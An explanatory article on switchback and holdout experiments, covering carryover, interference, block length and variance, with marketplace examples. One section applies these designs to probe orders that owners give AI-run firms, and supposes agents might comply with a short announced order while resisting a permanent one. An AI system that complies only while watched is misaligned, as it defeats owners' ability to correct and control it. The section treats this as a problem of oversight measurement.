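# Switchback and holdout experiments, and their use in testing whether AI-run firms follow new orders

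## What switchback and holdout experiments are

A switchback experiment is a test in which a firm puts a whole unit, such as a city, on a new policy or on its old one in successive blocks of time, in random order, and compares the results. A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users or places that the firm keeps off one or more changes for a long period, for comparison with everyone else. Ride-hailing companies, delivery companies and online marketplaces use both, mostly for questions about prices and dispatch that the more familiar A/B test answers badly. (An A/B test splits users at random into two groups, gives each group a different version of the product, and compares the groups.)

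### A fee for busy times

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, met the problem when it wanted to test "SOS pricing", a higher delivery fee that applies only when there are more orders than its couriers can carry. Every customer waits longer at these times. The fee leads some customers to order later or not at all and brings more couriers out to work, so the remaining deliveries should arrive sooner. Kastelman and Ramesh (2018), in *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash*, explain why the two obvious ways of testing this both fail.

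The simplest test is to turn the fee on and compare delivery times before and after. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average delivery took 45 minutes in the week before and 41 in the week after. If it rained in the first week and stayed dry in the second, the rain may account for the whole difference, as may a promotion that brought in extra orders in the first week. Kastelman and Ramesh name weather and promotions as things that move their delivery metrics a good deal, and DoorDash changes something nearly every day. A larger sample wouldn't help, because all the deliveries in a rainy week share the same rain. Holding everything else at the company constant wouldn't be enough either, because the weather would still change, and the dispatch team could make only one big change at a time. DoorDash still makes limited use of before-and-after comparisons. After launching a policy everywhere,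 it checks over a long period whether the metric moved in the direction the experiment predicted.

In an A/B test on customers, the weather doesn't skew the comparison, since both groups get the same rain. Half the customers get the new policy (the treatment), which here is the higher fee, and half get the old policy (the control). But both groups share the same couriers. When the higher fee puts off some customers, the couriers who would have served them are free to serve everyone else, including the control group.

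In another set of invented figures, the average delivery takes 50 minutes when no customers face the fee and 40 minutes when all of them do. When half of them face it, congestion eases by roughly half, and both groups wait about 45 minutes. The A/B test therefore shows no effect on delivery time, even though applying the fee to everyone would cut the average by ten minutes.

Interference occurs when one unit's policy changes another unit's outcome. Garg's Cornell University lecture, *Experimentation in marketplaces*, gives an example from ride-hailing. Drivers earn $30 an hour in a suburb with too many cars and $40 downtown. Uber sends half of the suburban drivers a message suggesting that they move downtown, and they go. They now earn $40 an hour, but so do the drivers who stayed, because they have fewer rivals. Comparing the two groups shows no gain from the message, even though it raised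 pay in both by $10 an hour.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. In another of Garg's examples, Airbnb cuts its fees on half of its listings, and bookings for those listings rise by 3%. When it cuts fees on all listings, total bookings stay flat. The earlier rise came from customers switching away from listings with higher fees.

Airbnb has measured this problem in a real test of a fee increase. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the higher fee listing by listing, as an ordinary A/B test would. In the rest, they assigned a single fee to each whole cluster, so that close competitors mostly faced the same fee. The listing-by-listing test suggested that the increase reduced bookings by 0.345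 per listing. Interference accounted for at least a fifth of that figure, and the share may be larger because clusters also compete with one another. Earlier studies cited in the paper put the overstatement as high as 100%. Interference hides the effect in the courier example but inflates it in the Airbnb test, so a firm cannot correct its A/B results by applying a standard discount.

### Switching a whole city

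If dividing the customers causes the trouble, the firm can put the whole city under one policy at a time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes how practitioners who want to test a new fare treat the city as a single unit. A unit is whatever the firm assigns to a policy as a whole, such as a customer in an A/B test or a city in the DoorDash case. Everyone then faces the same price at the same moment, so the firm has to compare different periods.

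In a switchback experiment, the firm divides time into blocks and keeps each unit's assigned policy fixed within a block. DoorDash typically used 30-minute blocks and regions roughly the size of a city. At the start of each block, its software randomly decided whether each region would have SOS pricing for the next half hour. The team then compared average delivery times in blocks with and without SOS pricing. Rain fell during both kinds of block, and only chance determined which kind got more of it.

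DoorDash flipped the coin again for every block. If it had flipped once and then alternated strictly, every block with the fee might have begun on the hour and every block without it on the half hour, and anything that happens on the hour, such as a change of shift, would have biased the comparison. Because each block gets its own flip, the policy may stay the same when a new block begins. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing firm that compares a fare of $2 a mile with one of $2.20. The firm divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and randomly draws a fare for each. If the first four draws are low, high, high, low, the higher fare runs through two consecutive blocks. These blocks are measured in requests instead of minutes, and either measure is valid.

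What the firm wants to learn is the total effect, the difference between having the new policy always on and having it always off. Over T periods, with Yₜ standing for the average delivery time in period t, it is

total effect = (1/T) × Σ [ Yₜ(always on) − Yₜ(always off) ],

where the sum runs over all the periods from 1 to T. With the invented figures above, it is 40 − 50, or minus ten minutes. A city cannot be always on and always off at once, so in any period the firm sees at most one of the two quantities in the brackets. Bojinov and colleagues add that it sometimes sees neither. A half hour with the fee that follows a half hour without it belongs, strictly, to neither history.

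That mixed history matters because of carryover, the effect of an earlier policy on outcomes after the switch. SOS pricing is meant to push some orders later. A customer who balks at the fee at 6:10 may order at 6:40, in a block without the fee, making that block busier than it would have been if the city had never had the fee. This makes the fee look better than it is. Couriers drawn out by the fee at 6:10 may also still be working at 6:40, which helps the block without the fee and makes the fee look worse. Hu and Wager (2024), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give a case where the bias could be severe. A careful dispatch rule leaves couriers well placed for later orders, so a cruder rule that follows it performs unusually well at the start of its block. A naive comparison then understates the careful rule's value.

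How long carryover lasts depends on the business. The effect of surge pricing in ride-hailing typically fades after one or two hours, according to Bojinov and colleagues, which is longer than DoorDash's half-hour block. Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, and Holtz and colleagues regard carryover there as a serious obstacle to switching. The usual remedies are to lengthen the blocks and to leave the first part of each block, called the burn-in, out of the analysis so that carryover can fade.

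### Keeping some cities off

DoorDash wanted to know about customer retention as well as delivery times, but switchbacks measure retention poorly. A customer who sees the fee on Tuesday at 6:00 but not at 6:30 has no steady experience of either policy, so her decision to leave the service in March is little evidence of what a permanent fee would do. Feng and Bauman (2022), in *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments*, make the same point about DoorDash's couriers, who may need several weeks to adjust their habits to a change.

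A holdout gives customers a steady experience. DoorDash could introduce the fee everywhere except in a few randomly chosen cities, wait half a year, and then compare how many customers had stayed in the cities with and without the fee. It would have to hold out whole cities rather than individual customers because customers in one city share couriers, which is also why the A/B test wouldn't work.

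The two designs look like this on a timetable. The entries in the first row are one possible run of coin flips.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchback: one city, by half hour | fee | no fee | no fee | fee | no fee | fee |
| Holdout: one held-out city, by month | no fee | no fee | no fee | no fee | no fee | no fee |

The switchback's row in the table contains both sides of its comparison, but the holdout is compared with all the cities that have had the fee for the same six months, and those cities are not in the table.

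In practice, most holdouts consist of users and cover many changes at once. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* gives the typical size as 1 to 5% of users. The control group in an A/B test receives the new feature as soon as the test ends and the feature ships, while a holdout continues without it. This lets a company measure the combined effect of everything it has shipped. Spotify found cases in which features that had each done well in their own tests did harm in combination over several months.

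Holdouts are long compared with ordinary experiments. Experts from 15 online platforms told Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Definitions tend to treat a holdout as permanent. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026), for example, describes users who never receive new features. In practice, holdouts are often temporary. In the version that Garg teaches, the firm releases the group at the end of each quarter and draws another.

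### From dairy cows to couriers

Switchbacks began on dairy farms. Brandt's *Tests of significance in reversal or switchback trials* (1938) set out how to analyse trials that switch the same animal back and forth between treatments. Hu and Wager trace the design to this work and to a 1941 study by Cochran and colleagues, both of which alternated each cow's diet to see how it affected her milk. The design addressed the large differences between cows, not interference, since one cow's feed has little effect on her neighbour's yield. If one group eats diet A and another eats diet B, a few naturally high-yielding cows in either group can hide the difference between the diets. When the same cow eats both diets, her natural yield cancels out of the comparison.

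A cow's yield also declines as the months pass after calving, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading here too. Suppose one cow gives 30 kilograms of milk a day on diet A, then 29 on diet B, then 26 on diet A again. Judging by the first two periods alone, diet B seems to lower her yield by a kilogram. But her yield was falling by two kilograms a period regardless of diet. The average of the two A periods is 28, which is what she would have given in the middle period on diet A, so diet B added a kilogram. Brandt extended Student's t-test (the standard check on whether an average difference is larger than chance would produce) to "differences higher than the first" for comparisons of this kind, which use three or more periods to remove a trend.

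Taylor and Armstrong (1953), in *The efficiency of some experimental designs used in dairy husbandry experiments*, used milk records from 48 complete lactations to estimate how much error each design would have left. Reversal designs were more precise than ordinary group trials, even after the group trials were adjusted for each cow's earlier record. Carryover, the lagged effect of past treatment, was already a known problem, and Cochran and colleagues had included a term for it in their equations.

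Technology firms took up the design for a different reason, interference, which occurs when a policy applied to some users also affects others. Lyft's three-part series *Experimentation in a Ridesharing Marketplace* (2016) opens with this problem, which arises in ridesharing because everyone competes for the same cars. In *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, Pankratev (2026), writing from DoorDash, lists DoorDash, Lyft and Airbnb among the firms that use switchbacks widely, and gives interference as the reason.

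### Temporary orders to a firm run by AI

An AI-run firm is a business whose operating decisions are mostly made by AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks with little supervision. Its owners are the people who can give it orders. A probe order is a temporary instruction the owners give mainly to find out whether the firm follows it. Compliance is how closely the firm's conduct, measured independently, matches the order. If agents ran the delivery company, the owners might tell them to drop the busy-time fee in one city for two weeks and then restore it. The owners would check compliance using the charges on customers' cards, not the agents' own report.

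Owners may be able to give such an order and measure the response in the way that DoorDash swaps a pricing policy. An owner with one firm cannot split it into two random halves, and Bojinov and colleagues recommend switchbacks when units are few. They mention earlier work that used the design to compare algorithms with humans at executing large financial trades. But applying the design to AI-run firms still relies on an analogy, which is weak in at least two ways.

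Experimenters running a commercial switchback take for granted that the assigned policy takes effect. DoorDash's software looks up the policy for the region and applies it, and the experiment measures how the policy affects delivery times. Bojinov and colleagues explicitly assume that there is no non-compliance. A probe order, however, is meant to test whether the firm complies, and a change in delivery times is at best indirect evidence that it did.

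The other problem is anticipation, which means acting now on a policy one expects later. In Liu and Zhong's example, a rider turns down a trip because the firm has announced a lower fare for the next block. Commercial firms can mostly avoid this by keeping the schedule secret. Bojinov and colleagues observe that a ride-hailing passenger does not know the price in the next hour. But agents under a two-week order know when it will end if the owners have told them. They could follow it fully because it is short, and still resist the same order if it were permanent.

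## Choosing between switching over time and holding units out

The right design depends on whether one unit's policy changes another unit's outcome, how quickly the effect appears and fades, whether the firm can withdraw the policy, and how many separate units it has. If users don't affect one another, the firm can randomise users. If they do, it has to randomise something larger, such as a city. It can switch each city back and forth if the effect appears and fades quickly, but if the effect is slow, it has to keep each city on one policy for months. It also cannot use switching if it cannot withdraw the policy. The number of units limits how small an effect the test can find.

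### Do units interfere?

User-level randomisation is the ordinary A/B test. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes its two common forms in a marketplace, which randomise either the supply side, such as drivers, or the demand side, such as riders. A platform with millions of users gets millions of separate random draws, so the test has high power, meaning a high probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Each user also stays on one policy throughout, so the test can detect slow changes in habit, but its main weakness is interference.

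Interference is a matter of degree, however. Feng and Bauman give the example of a DoorDash change that affects only flower deliveries, about 1% of orders. Two flower orders rarely compete for the same couriers, so an A/B test would be only slightly biased, and the team may accept that bias in return for more statistical power.

A firm may also have reasons unrelated to shared couriers for not splitting users. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, point out that charging customers different prices for the same item could amount to price discrimination. They also describe a shop that tests two display names for a water bottle. If the shop splits its users, outside search engines find two versions of the same page, and the test misses any effect of the new name on the bottle's search ranking. Randomising items instead of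 users avoids both problems, because everyone sees the same version of an item at any given time.

When interference is strong, the firm has to use units large enough to contain most of it, as DoorDash did with city-sized regions and Airbnb did with clusters of similar listings.

### How fast does the effect appear and fade?

Switching works when the effect appears well within a block and disappears soon after it, as many effects in ride-hailing do. Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, analysed 149 two-week experiments that a ride-sharing platform ran across 114 markets, with blocks of 56 minutes. For each experiment in each market, they traced how the policy's effect on ride requests changed in the minutes after the policy began. In 68% of the 890 curves, the effect changed sign. A new surge-pricing rule could produce this pattern because higher prices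 put riders off at once, then attract drivers, which shortens waits and brings riders back. The minute-by-minute estimates were noisy, so chance may account for some of the reversals, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers extended the curves to 112 minutes. In Hu and Wager's simulator, which uses New York taxi records, blocks of about 67 minutes were long enough for most carryover to fade.

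LinkedIn has slower effects to measure. A change to its feed alters how much feedback posts get, and their creators may post more or less over the following days in response. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, argue that switchbacks are a poor way to measure this response, or the similar response of employers who post jobs. A creator who got more feedback under the new ranking may keep posting after the old one returns, which puts part of the effect into the control blocks. Short blocks would miss outcomes that take days to develop. Creators' activity is also strongly correlated from one period to the next, so the estimate would be less precise than one from a test that randomises groups of people.

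A two-week experiment can randomize 360 blocks of 56 minutes but only two blocks of a week. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) reports that ride-hailing experiments seldom last more than two weeks and typically look for effects of 0.5% to 2%. Two one-week blocks are too few to detect effects that small.

But Su and Yan did not run a switchback for comparison, and their reasons don't support the general conclusion they draw about two-sided marketplaces. Ride-hailing is also a two-sided marketplace, and a surge price can bring drivers out within the hour. Su and Yan's reasons apply to any outcome that takes days to respond, in any business. A DoorDash courier may accept a better-paid order within seconds but take weeks to change how many evenings she works. A firm should therefore consider how quickly each outcome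 it wants to measure responds, and it may need two designs to test one policy.

LinkedIn instead builds clusters of people. It randomly divides creators into two groups and puts each viewer in the group whose creators' posts she has seen most. For the whole test, viewers in one group get the new ranking and viewers in the other get the old one, while LinkedIn measures what the creators do. Some of a creator's audience lands in the other group, and in LinkedIn's data this share began at 30%. Su and Yan cut it to 17.5% by repeatedly removing the creators who contributed most to it and reassigning their viewers, while keeping 83% of the 2.2 million creators.

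The remaining leakage shrinks the measured effect. If 20% of the audience on each side is misplaced, the test compares creators with 80% of their viewers on the new ranking to creators with 20%. Su and Yan assume that each extra viewer adds the same amount, which means the test measures only 0.6 of the true effect, so they divide the result by 0.6. A 14-day test of this kind found that a ranking designed to encourage feedback increased creators' activity and retention. A one-week test found that a better ranking for job seekers improved the performance of job postings.

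Holding out individual users suits slow effects when those users barely affect one another. It is easy to run and has high statistical power, but it misses effects that reach people through the shared market. sysdesign-wiki's *Beyond A/B Testing* (2026), a summary of a post by two Lyft engineers, describes how bonuses for drivers put more cars on the road, which lowers surge prices, gives riders better trips, and leads them to ride more in later months. Riders in a held-out group would get the same lower prices. Lyft therefore compares whole regions to check its forecasts of long-run effects. It uses switchbacks to measure how a policy changes waits and surge prices, and user-level tests to measure how bad experiences change a person's later riding. The regional tests measure the whole chain of effects, but they have low power, and the regions often differed before the test began.

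Feng and Bauman describe DoorDash's version of this problem as a "randomization trilemma". A switchback leaves little interference and has moderate power, but it cannot measure how couriers learn. Randomising individual couriers captures learning with high power, but interference is severe. Keeping whole markets on one policy limits interference and captures learning, but power is low because DoorDash has far fewer markets than couriers.

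The team runs a market-level test on its own only when it expects an effect much larger than the smallest one the test could detect. To make the two sides comparable, it may sort markets into nine groups, by high, medium or low values on two metrics, and then split each group at random. More often it runs a switchback for delivery quality and a courier-level test for retention. The two tests cannot use the same market at once, so the team either runs one after the other or divides the markets between them, say 70 to 30, so that both finish together. Feng and Bauman often prefer to run the switchback first, because if it shows disappointing delivery quality, the team can revise the policy before starting the weeks-long retention test.

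This pairing is a compromise because the courier-level test is still subject to interference. Suppose higher pay leads the treated couriers to take more of the available orders. The control couriers lose work, some quit, and the pay rise appears to improve retention more than it would if everyone received it.

### Can the policy be reversed?

A firm can switch a policy back and forth only if withdrawing it roughly restores the earlier conditions. This is usually true of a dispatch rule, because the software can load the old rule in the next block, but not of a contract with a restaurant chain, because the firm cannot cancel its terms every week.

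The usual design for policies of this kind is a staggered rollout, in which units adopt the new policy at different times and none goes back. Units still waiting show what would have happened without the policy, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do. If the firm randomizes the order of adoption, it avoids starting with the cities where it expects the best results.

*Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, 2019) works out how fast such a rollout should go. If the policy affects outcomes only in the current period, the share of units on it should rise in a straight line. With twelve cities and six months, for example, the firm might have one city on the new policy in the first month, then three, five, seven, nine and eleven. If each period's treatment also affects later periods, the share should start lower and end higher than that straight line.

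The main weakness of a staggered rollout is that the comparison group shrinks over time. In the example, only one city remains on the old policy in the last month. Suppliers in the later cities may also hear of the new terms and delay signing, so their behavior no longer shows what would have happened without the policy. But a staggered rollout works well even when units differ greatly in size. Pankratev cites research on medical trials of this form in which unequal sizes caused no notable loss of statistical power, whereas he finds that unequal sizes seriously weaken switchbacks.

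### How many separate units are there?

A firm with a single indivisible unit can randomise only over time. Switching the whole market keeps all the interference between users inside the unit, so the firm doesn't need to know which users affect each other. But a storm or a football match affects only the results for whichever treatment is running at the time, so the firm needs many time blocks to average such events out.

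DoorDash randomises region-time pairs across its many regions. Kastelman and Ramesh explain that the regions' coin flips are independent, so one region may move to a new algorithm just as another returns to the old one. With half-hour blocks, a company with 100 regions makes 4,800 flips a day, instead of the 48 it would make if all regions switched together. A storm that covers all the regions then affects both policies at the same time.

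Smaller regions and shorter blocks give still more flips, but they also add bias. Kastelman and Ramesh give the example of a dispatch algorithm that often puts off long deliveries. In a short block, many of those orders are still waiting when the old algorithm takes over. The new algorithm's delivery times then look faster only because the old one completes the slow deliveries. Feng and Bauman add that interference persists at the borders between units, in both space and time, and that more deliveries fall near a border when units are small.

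In *Clustered Switchback Experiments*, Jia, Kallus and Yu (2023) address spillovers between neighbouring regions by grouping them into clusters and flipping one coin per cluster in each time block. Suppose a region's results depend on its own policy and those of two neighbours, in the current block and the one before. Its results then reflect a single policy only when all six assignments match. If each region has its own coin, the chance of this is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. If all three regions are in one cluster, only two flips have to match, and the chance is 1 in 2.

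Jia and colleagues prove that, if regions form good clusters and past effects fade quickly, the mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/(N × T), where N is the number of regions and T the number of periods. Doubling the number of regions then helps about as much as doubling the number of periods. The evidence is theoretical and simulated, and the firm has to know which regions affect which. Clustering also leaves fewer independent random assignments, so it is worthwhile only where there is substantial interference between regions.

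A firm can gain precision in another way by balancing the assignments. Masoero, Imbens and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient switchback experiments via multiple randomization designs*, give an example with six units and eight periods. Every unit has the new policy in exactly four periods, and every period has exactly three units on it. A unit with high sales therefore counts equally on both sides, as does a busy day. Write σ²ᵤ for the variance between units, σ²ₚ for the variance between periods, and σ²ᵣ for the remaining noise. With half the assignments on each policy, the leading terms in the variance of each policy's estimated average are:

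- randomising units only: σ²ᵤ/N + σ²ᵣ/(N × T)
- randomising periods only: σ²ₚ/T + σ²ᵣ/(N × T)
- balancing across both: σ²ᵣ/(N × T)

With 100 units, 14 days and all three variances set to 1, these come to about 0.0107, 0.0721 and 0.0007. The balanced design's variance is one-fifteenth that of the units-only design. The calculation assumes no interference or carryover.

Missault and colleagues extended balanced designs to allow for carryover and tried them in two live experiments at an online shop. One tested whether human editing of machine-translated product pages increased sales, using the same 40,581 items in both designs. The other tested a machine-learning model that rewrote product titles to match the items' listed attributes. For this second experiment, they grouped similar products into families, assigned 17,000 families to a switchback, and put the other 82,443 in a test that kept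 each family on one policy. The brackets give confidence intervals, and conversion is the rate at which shoppers buy.

| Change tested | Design | Effect on sales in dollars | Effect on conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited translations | Users randomised, 8 weeks | +0.70% (−1.34 to 2.74) | +1.75% (0.35 to 3.14) |
| Edited translations | Balanced switchback, 14 days | +2.49% (0.80 to 4.19) | +2.51% (0.96 to 4.05) |
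| New titles | Families randomised, 4 weeks | −2.60% (−6.44 to 1.14) | −4.05% (−7.63 to −0.46) |
| New titles | Balanced switchback, 14 days | −2.60% (−4.43 to −0.77) | −2.59% (−4.14 to −1.04) |

The title experiment is the fairer comparison because both designs randomised product families. The switchback's intervals were about half as wide, although it used about a fifth as many families and ran for half as long. The two designs' results overlap, which is reassuring but does not prove either right, because the true effects are unknown. The switchbacks also assumed that carryover lasts at most one day. An outside search engine may take longer to respond to a new title, in which case the switchback would miss part of the indirect effect that was a reason for randomising items.

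Balancing doesn't remove shared shocks that are specific to one region at one time, such as rain over one city on one evening. Pankratev shows that these shocks remain a problem, especially when regions differ greatly in size. In a case he considers typical, each region-hour has 20 orders on average, with a standard deviation 1.5 times that average, and shared shocks make up 20% of the total variance. The noise of individual orders contributes 1/20, or 0.05, as it would in an A/B test. Shared shocks add 0.20 × (1 + 1.5²), or 0.65. The total is 0.70, which is 14 times the A/B figure, so a switchback with independent coin flips needs 14 times as much data as an A/B test for the same power.

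Doubling the number of orders in the same regions reduces the total variance only from 0.70 to 0.675, while doubling the number of regions or the length of the test halves it. The A/B test in this comparison would give a precise estimate, but one biased by interference. The comparison shows how much precision a firm gives up to avoid that bias.

Firms often cannot add regions. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues, 2026) describes firms with only tens to hundreds of regions, some of them outliers, such as the Paris region in France. In any given week, Paris can dominate the results for whichever policy it has. At the start of each period, the paper's method randomly assigns policies to regions and compares the two groups on earlier results and other known characteristics. If the groups differ too much, the software draws a new assignment. This improves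 precision when last week's results predict this week's. Zeng and colleagues found this improvement in simulations but report no live experiment.

### Six policies and their designs

The table applies the four questions to six policies that a delivery company or marketplace might test. DoorDash uses switchbacks for dispatch algorithms and surge fees, but the other matches are inferences from the evidence above.

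| Policy | Design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch rule | Switchback on region-time pairs | Orders share couriers, most effects fade within hours, and software can restore the old rule at once |
| Surge price | Switchback on city-sized regions, with some cities held out if retention matters | Customers share couriers, and blocks must be long enough for couriers to respond to the price |
| Courier pay | Whole cities kept on each pay rate for months | Couriers compete for the same orders and take weeks to change their habits |
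| Search ranking | Clusters of sellers and their usual buyers, each kept on one ranking for at least two weeks | Sellers respond over days to what buyers do |
| Supplier contract | Staggered rollout by region, in random order | The firm cannot withdraw signed terms from one block to the next |
| Refund rule | User-level randomisation, with a group of users held out for longer | One customer's refund hardly affects another's, but effects on loyalty and misuse may take months to appear |

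## Setting the length of each period when effects carry over

A firm planning a switchback must decide how long each block should last. In a short block, much of what the firm measures still reflects the previous policy, so the firm compares two mixtures of the policies. Long blocks avoid most of this mixing, but fewer of them fit in a two-week test, so chance affects the result more.

### How much of the effect a block captures

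Suppose the effect of a new policy approaches full size exponentially. In a city that has never had the policy, the effect after s minutes is 1 − exp(−s/c) of full size, where the time constant c sets the speed. With c = 30 minutes, the effect reaches 63% of full size after half an hour, 86% after an hour and 98% after two hours. When the firm withdraws the policy, the effect fades at the same rate.

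The firm flips a fair coin at the start of every block of length l. Write x for the level of the effect at that moment, as a share of its full size. Since the coin has nothing to do with the past, x is the same on average in blocks with the policy and blocks without it. After s minutes, the level is 1 − (1 − x) × exp(−s/c) if the policy is on and x × exp(−s/c) if it is off. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 − exp(−s/c), and x drops out. Averaging this difference over the whole block gives

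measured share of the true effect = 1 − (c/l) × (1 − exp(−l/c)).

With 30-minute blocks, the share is 37%. In the earlier example, where a permanent busy-time fee cuts the average delivery by ten minutes, the experiment would show a cut of only 3.7 minutes. Two-hour blocks raise the share to 75%. If the firm also drops the first hour of each block as burn-in, the share rises to 94%.

These figures depend on assigning periods by coin flip. If the firm strictly alternates instead, the policy always comes on when the effect is at its lowest and goes off when the effect is at its highest, so the firm captures much less of the effect. The table shows the calculation for both kinds of assignment.

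| Block length | Blocks in two weeks | Share measured, fair coin | Share measured, strict alternation | Share measured, fair coin and first hour dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 672 | 37% | 8% | no data left |
| 1 hour | 336 | 57% | 24% | no data left |
| 2 hours | 168 | 75% | 52% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 84 | 88% | 75% | 98% |

A firm that knew the time constant could keep its 30-minute blocks and divide the result by 0.37. But this would also multiply the standard error by 2.7, and firms rarely know the time constant or even whether the effect grows exponentially.

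### If carryover ends after a known time

Bojinov and colleagues start from a simpler assumption. They divide the test into T periods and suppose that the outcome in each period depends only on the policy in that period and in the m periods before it. A period is clean if the same policy was in force for all m + 1 of them. Their estimate uses only clean periods:

estimate = (1/(T − m)) × Σ [ Yₜ × Onₜ / P(Onₜ = 1) − Yₜ × Offₜ / P(Offₜ = 1) ],

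where the sum runs from period m + 1 to period T. Onₜ is 1 if the new policy was in force throughout periods t − m to t and 0 otherwise, and Offₜ is the same for the old policy. Dividing by the probability makes up for the discarded periods. If a period had a one-in-four chance of being clean under the new policy, its outcome counts four times when it is. (Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimator.) If m is correct, the estimate equals the total effect over those periods on average across all possible runs of coin flips.

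The firm can still choose when to flip the coin. Bojinov and colleagues look for the schedule with the smallest mean squared error when outcomes of a given maximum size follow the least favourable pattern. When T = nm for a whole number n of at least 4, they prove that the firm should flip a fair coin at the start of periods

1, 2m + 1, 3m + 1, …, (n − 2)m + 1.

Each block therefore lasts m periods, except the first and last, which last 2m. A block of m periods is too short to produce a clean period by itself, so the design relies on the coin often giving the same policy twice in a row.

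Two weeks of hourly data with a carryover of two hours gives T = 336, m = 2 and n = 168. The firm flips its coin at the start of hours 1, 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 333, which makes 166 flips. Hour 9 depends on hours 7, 8 and 9, and hour 10 depends on hours 8, 9 and 10. Both hours are clean if the flips at hours 7 and 9 agree, which happens half the time. Each hour has a 1/4 chance of being clean under the new policy, in which case its outcome gets a weight of 4.

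Making the first and last blocks longer saves some data. Hours 1 and 2 can't be used in any case, because the hours before them fall outside the test. If the firm flipped the coin again at hour 3, hours 3 and 4 would be clean only half the time. Waiting until hour 5 guarantees that they are clean, and the longer last block does the same for hours 335 and 336. On average, the firm can use 169 of its 336 hours.

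A rough calculation with m = 2 compares this optimal schedule with flipping a coin every period and flipping one every three periods. Suppose the outcome is a constant B whatever the policy, so the true effect is zero and any nonzero estimate is error. The mean squared error is then about 32B²/T for the optimal schedule, 40B²/T for flipping every period and 33B²/T for flipping every three. Flipping every period has the highest error because a period is clean only if its coin flip matches the previous two. Only a quarter of periods meet that condition, and each gets a weight of 8, which makes the estimate more variable.

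The optimal schedule's standard error is about 2% lower than that of three-period blocks and about 12% lower than that of flipping every period. A firm that roughly matches its blocks to the carryover therefore gets most of the benefit, if it has the right value of m.

If the firm sets m too high, the estimate remains unbiased, because an hour that follows four hours of the same policy is also free of carryover that lasts only two. But the estimate becomes noisier. In the constant-outcome case, the mean squared error of the optimal schedule is about 16mB²/T, so a firm that assumes carryover lasts four hours when it lasts two doubles that error and widens its confidence interval by about 41%.

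Setting m too low is worse. Suppose the firm assumes that effects carry over for one hour, but they last two. It treats an hour as free of carryover from the other policy if the previous hour had the same policy, though half the time the hour before that had the other policy. The firm then estimates the effect of holding a policy for two hours after a random history. This may be far from the total effect, and running the test for longer won't bring it closer. The firm can see a wide interval in its results, but it can't see this bias unless it tests for longer carryover.

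### Blocks of random length

The theorem's schedule is the best only among designs that fix the possible switching times in advance and flip a coin at each. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, drops this restriction. In Hu's designs, the firm draws a random length for each run of a policy and switches to the other policy when the run ends.

The familiar designs are special cases. Strict alternation gives every run the same length. With a coin flip at every block, half of all runs last one block, a quarter last two, an eighth last three, and so on. These proportions are a by-product of flipping a coin on a fixed grid, and they are wasteful when each block lasts only as long as the carryover. Runs of one block then produce no clean data, while one run in eight lasts at least four blocks, during which the firm learns nothing about the other policy.

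Hu's improved rule uses two switching rates. Until a run has lasted as long as the carryover period, the firm switches at a low rate, so most runs last long enough to produce clean data. After that, it switches at a much higher rate, so few runs last very long. As the test grows longer, this reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% compared with flipping a coin for each fixed block. The best early rate is low but not zero, so the firm sometimes ends a run before it has produced any clean data. Presumably these early switches keep the switching times from becoming too regular.

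Switching on a regular schedule can mislead a firm because demand also follows regular cycles. Hu gives the example of a ride-hailing firm that switches every hour. The hour from 8 to 9 in the morning then has the same policy every day, and the firm may mistake the morning peak for an effect of that policy. Longer blocks can have the same problem. With two hours of carryover, strictly alternating four-hour blocks leave half of all hours clean, the same share as the coin-flip design above, but the pattern repeats every eight hours, so each hour of the day still has one policy throughout the test. A firm can choose a block length that avoids the daily cycle, but its schedule may still match some other cycle, such as another team's experiment.

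Hu's 32% is a theoretical worst-case result. Like the earlier theorem, it holds only if carryover ends after a known time. It also doesn't account for what a firm knows about its daily and weekly patterns, which the firm could use to balance the two policies.

### If carryover fades but never ends

In many systems, carryover never stops. If a dispatch rule sends one driver across town, the next rider gets a different driver, who is then unavailable somewhere else, and so on. Hu and Wager point out that the estimator above, taken literally, would be useless here because no period after the first switch would be free of carryover.

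They assume instead that the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. Two copies of a city might differ only in that one has had the new policy all afternoon. If both have the same policy from 6:00 on, their states, such as where the drivers are and how many riders are waiting, at first have different probability distributions. They assume that the difference between these distributions then falls in each period to at most exp(−1/t_mix) of its previous size, where t_mix is called the mixing time. After three mixing times, at most 5% of the difference is left. The weather and demand may change in any way during the test, and the firm doesn't have to observe any part of the state.

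The simplest analysis compares average outcomes in blocks with and without the policy and leaves nothing out. Its bias is roughly proportional to t_mix/l, the share of each block that carryover spoils. Its variance is roughly proportional to l/T, because a test of T periods has T/l blocks. Leaving constants aside, the mean squared error is

(t_mix/l)² + l/T.

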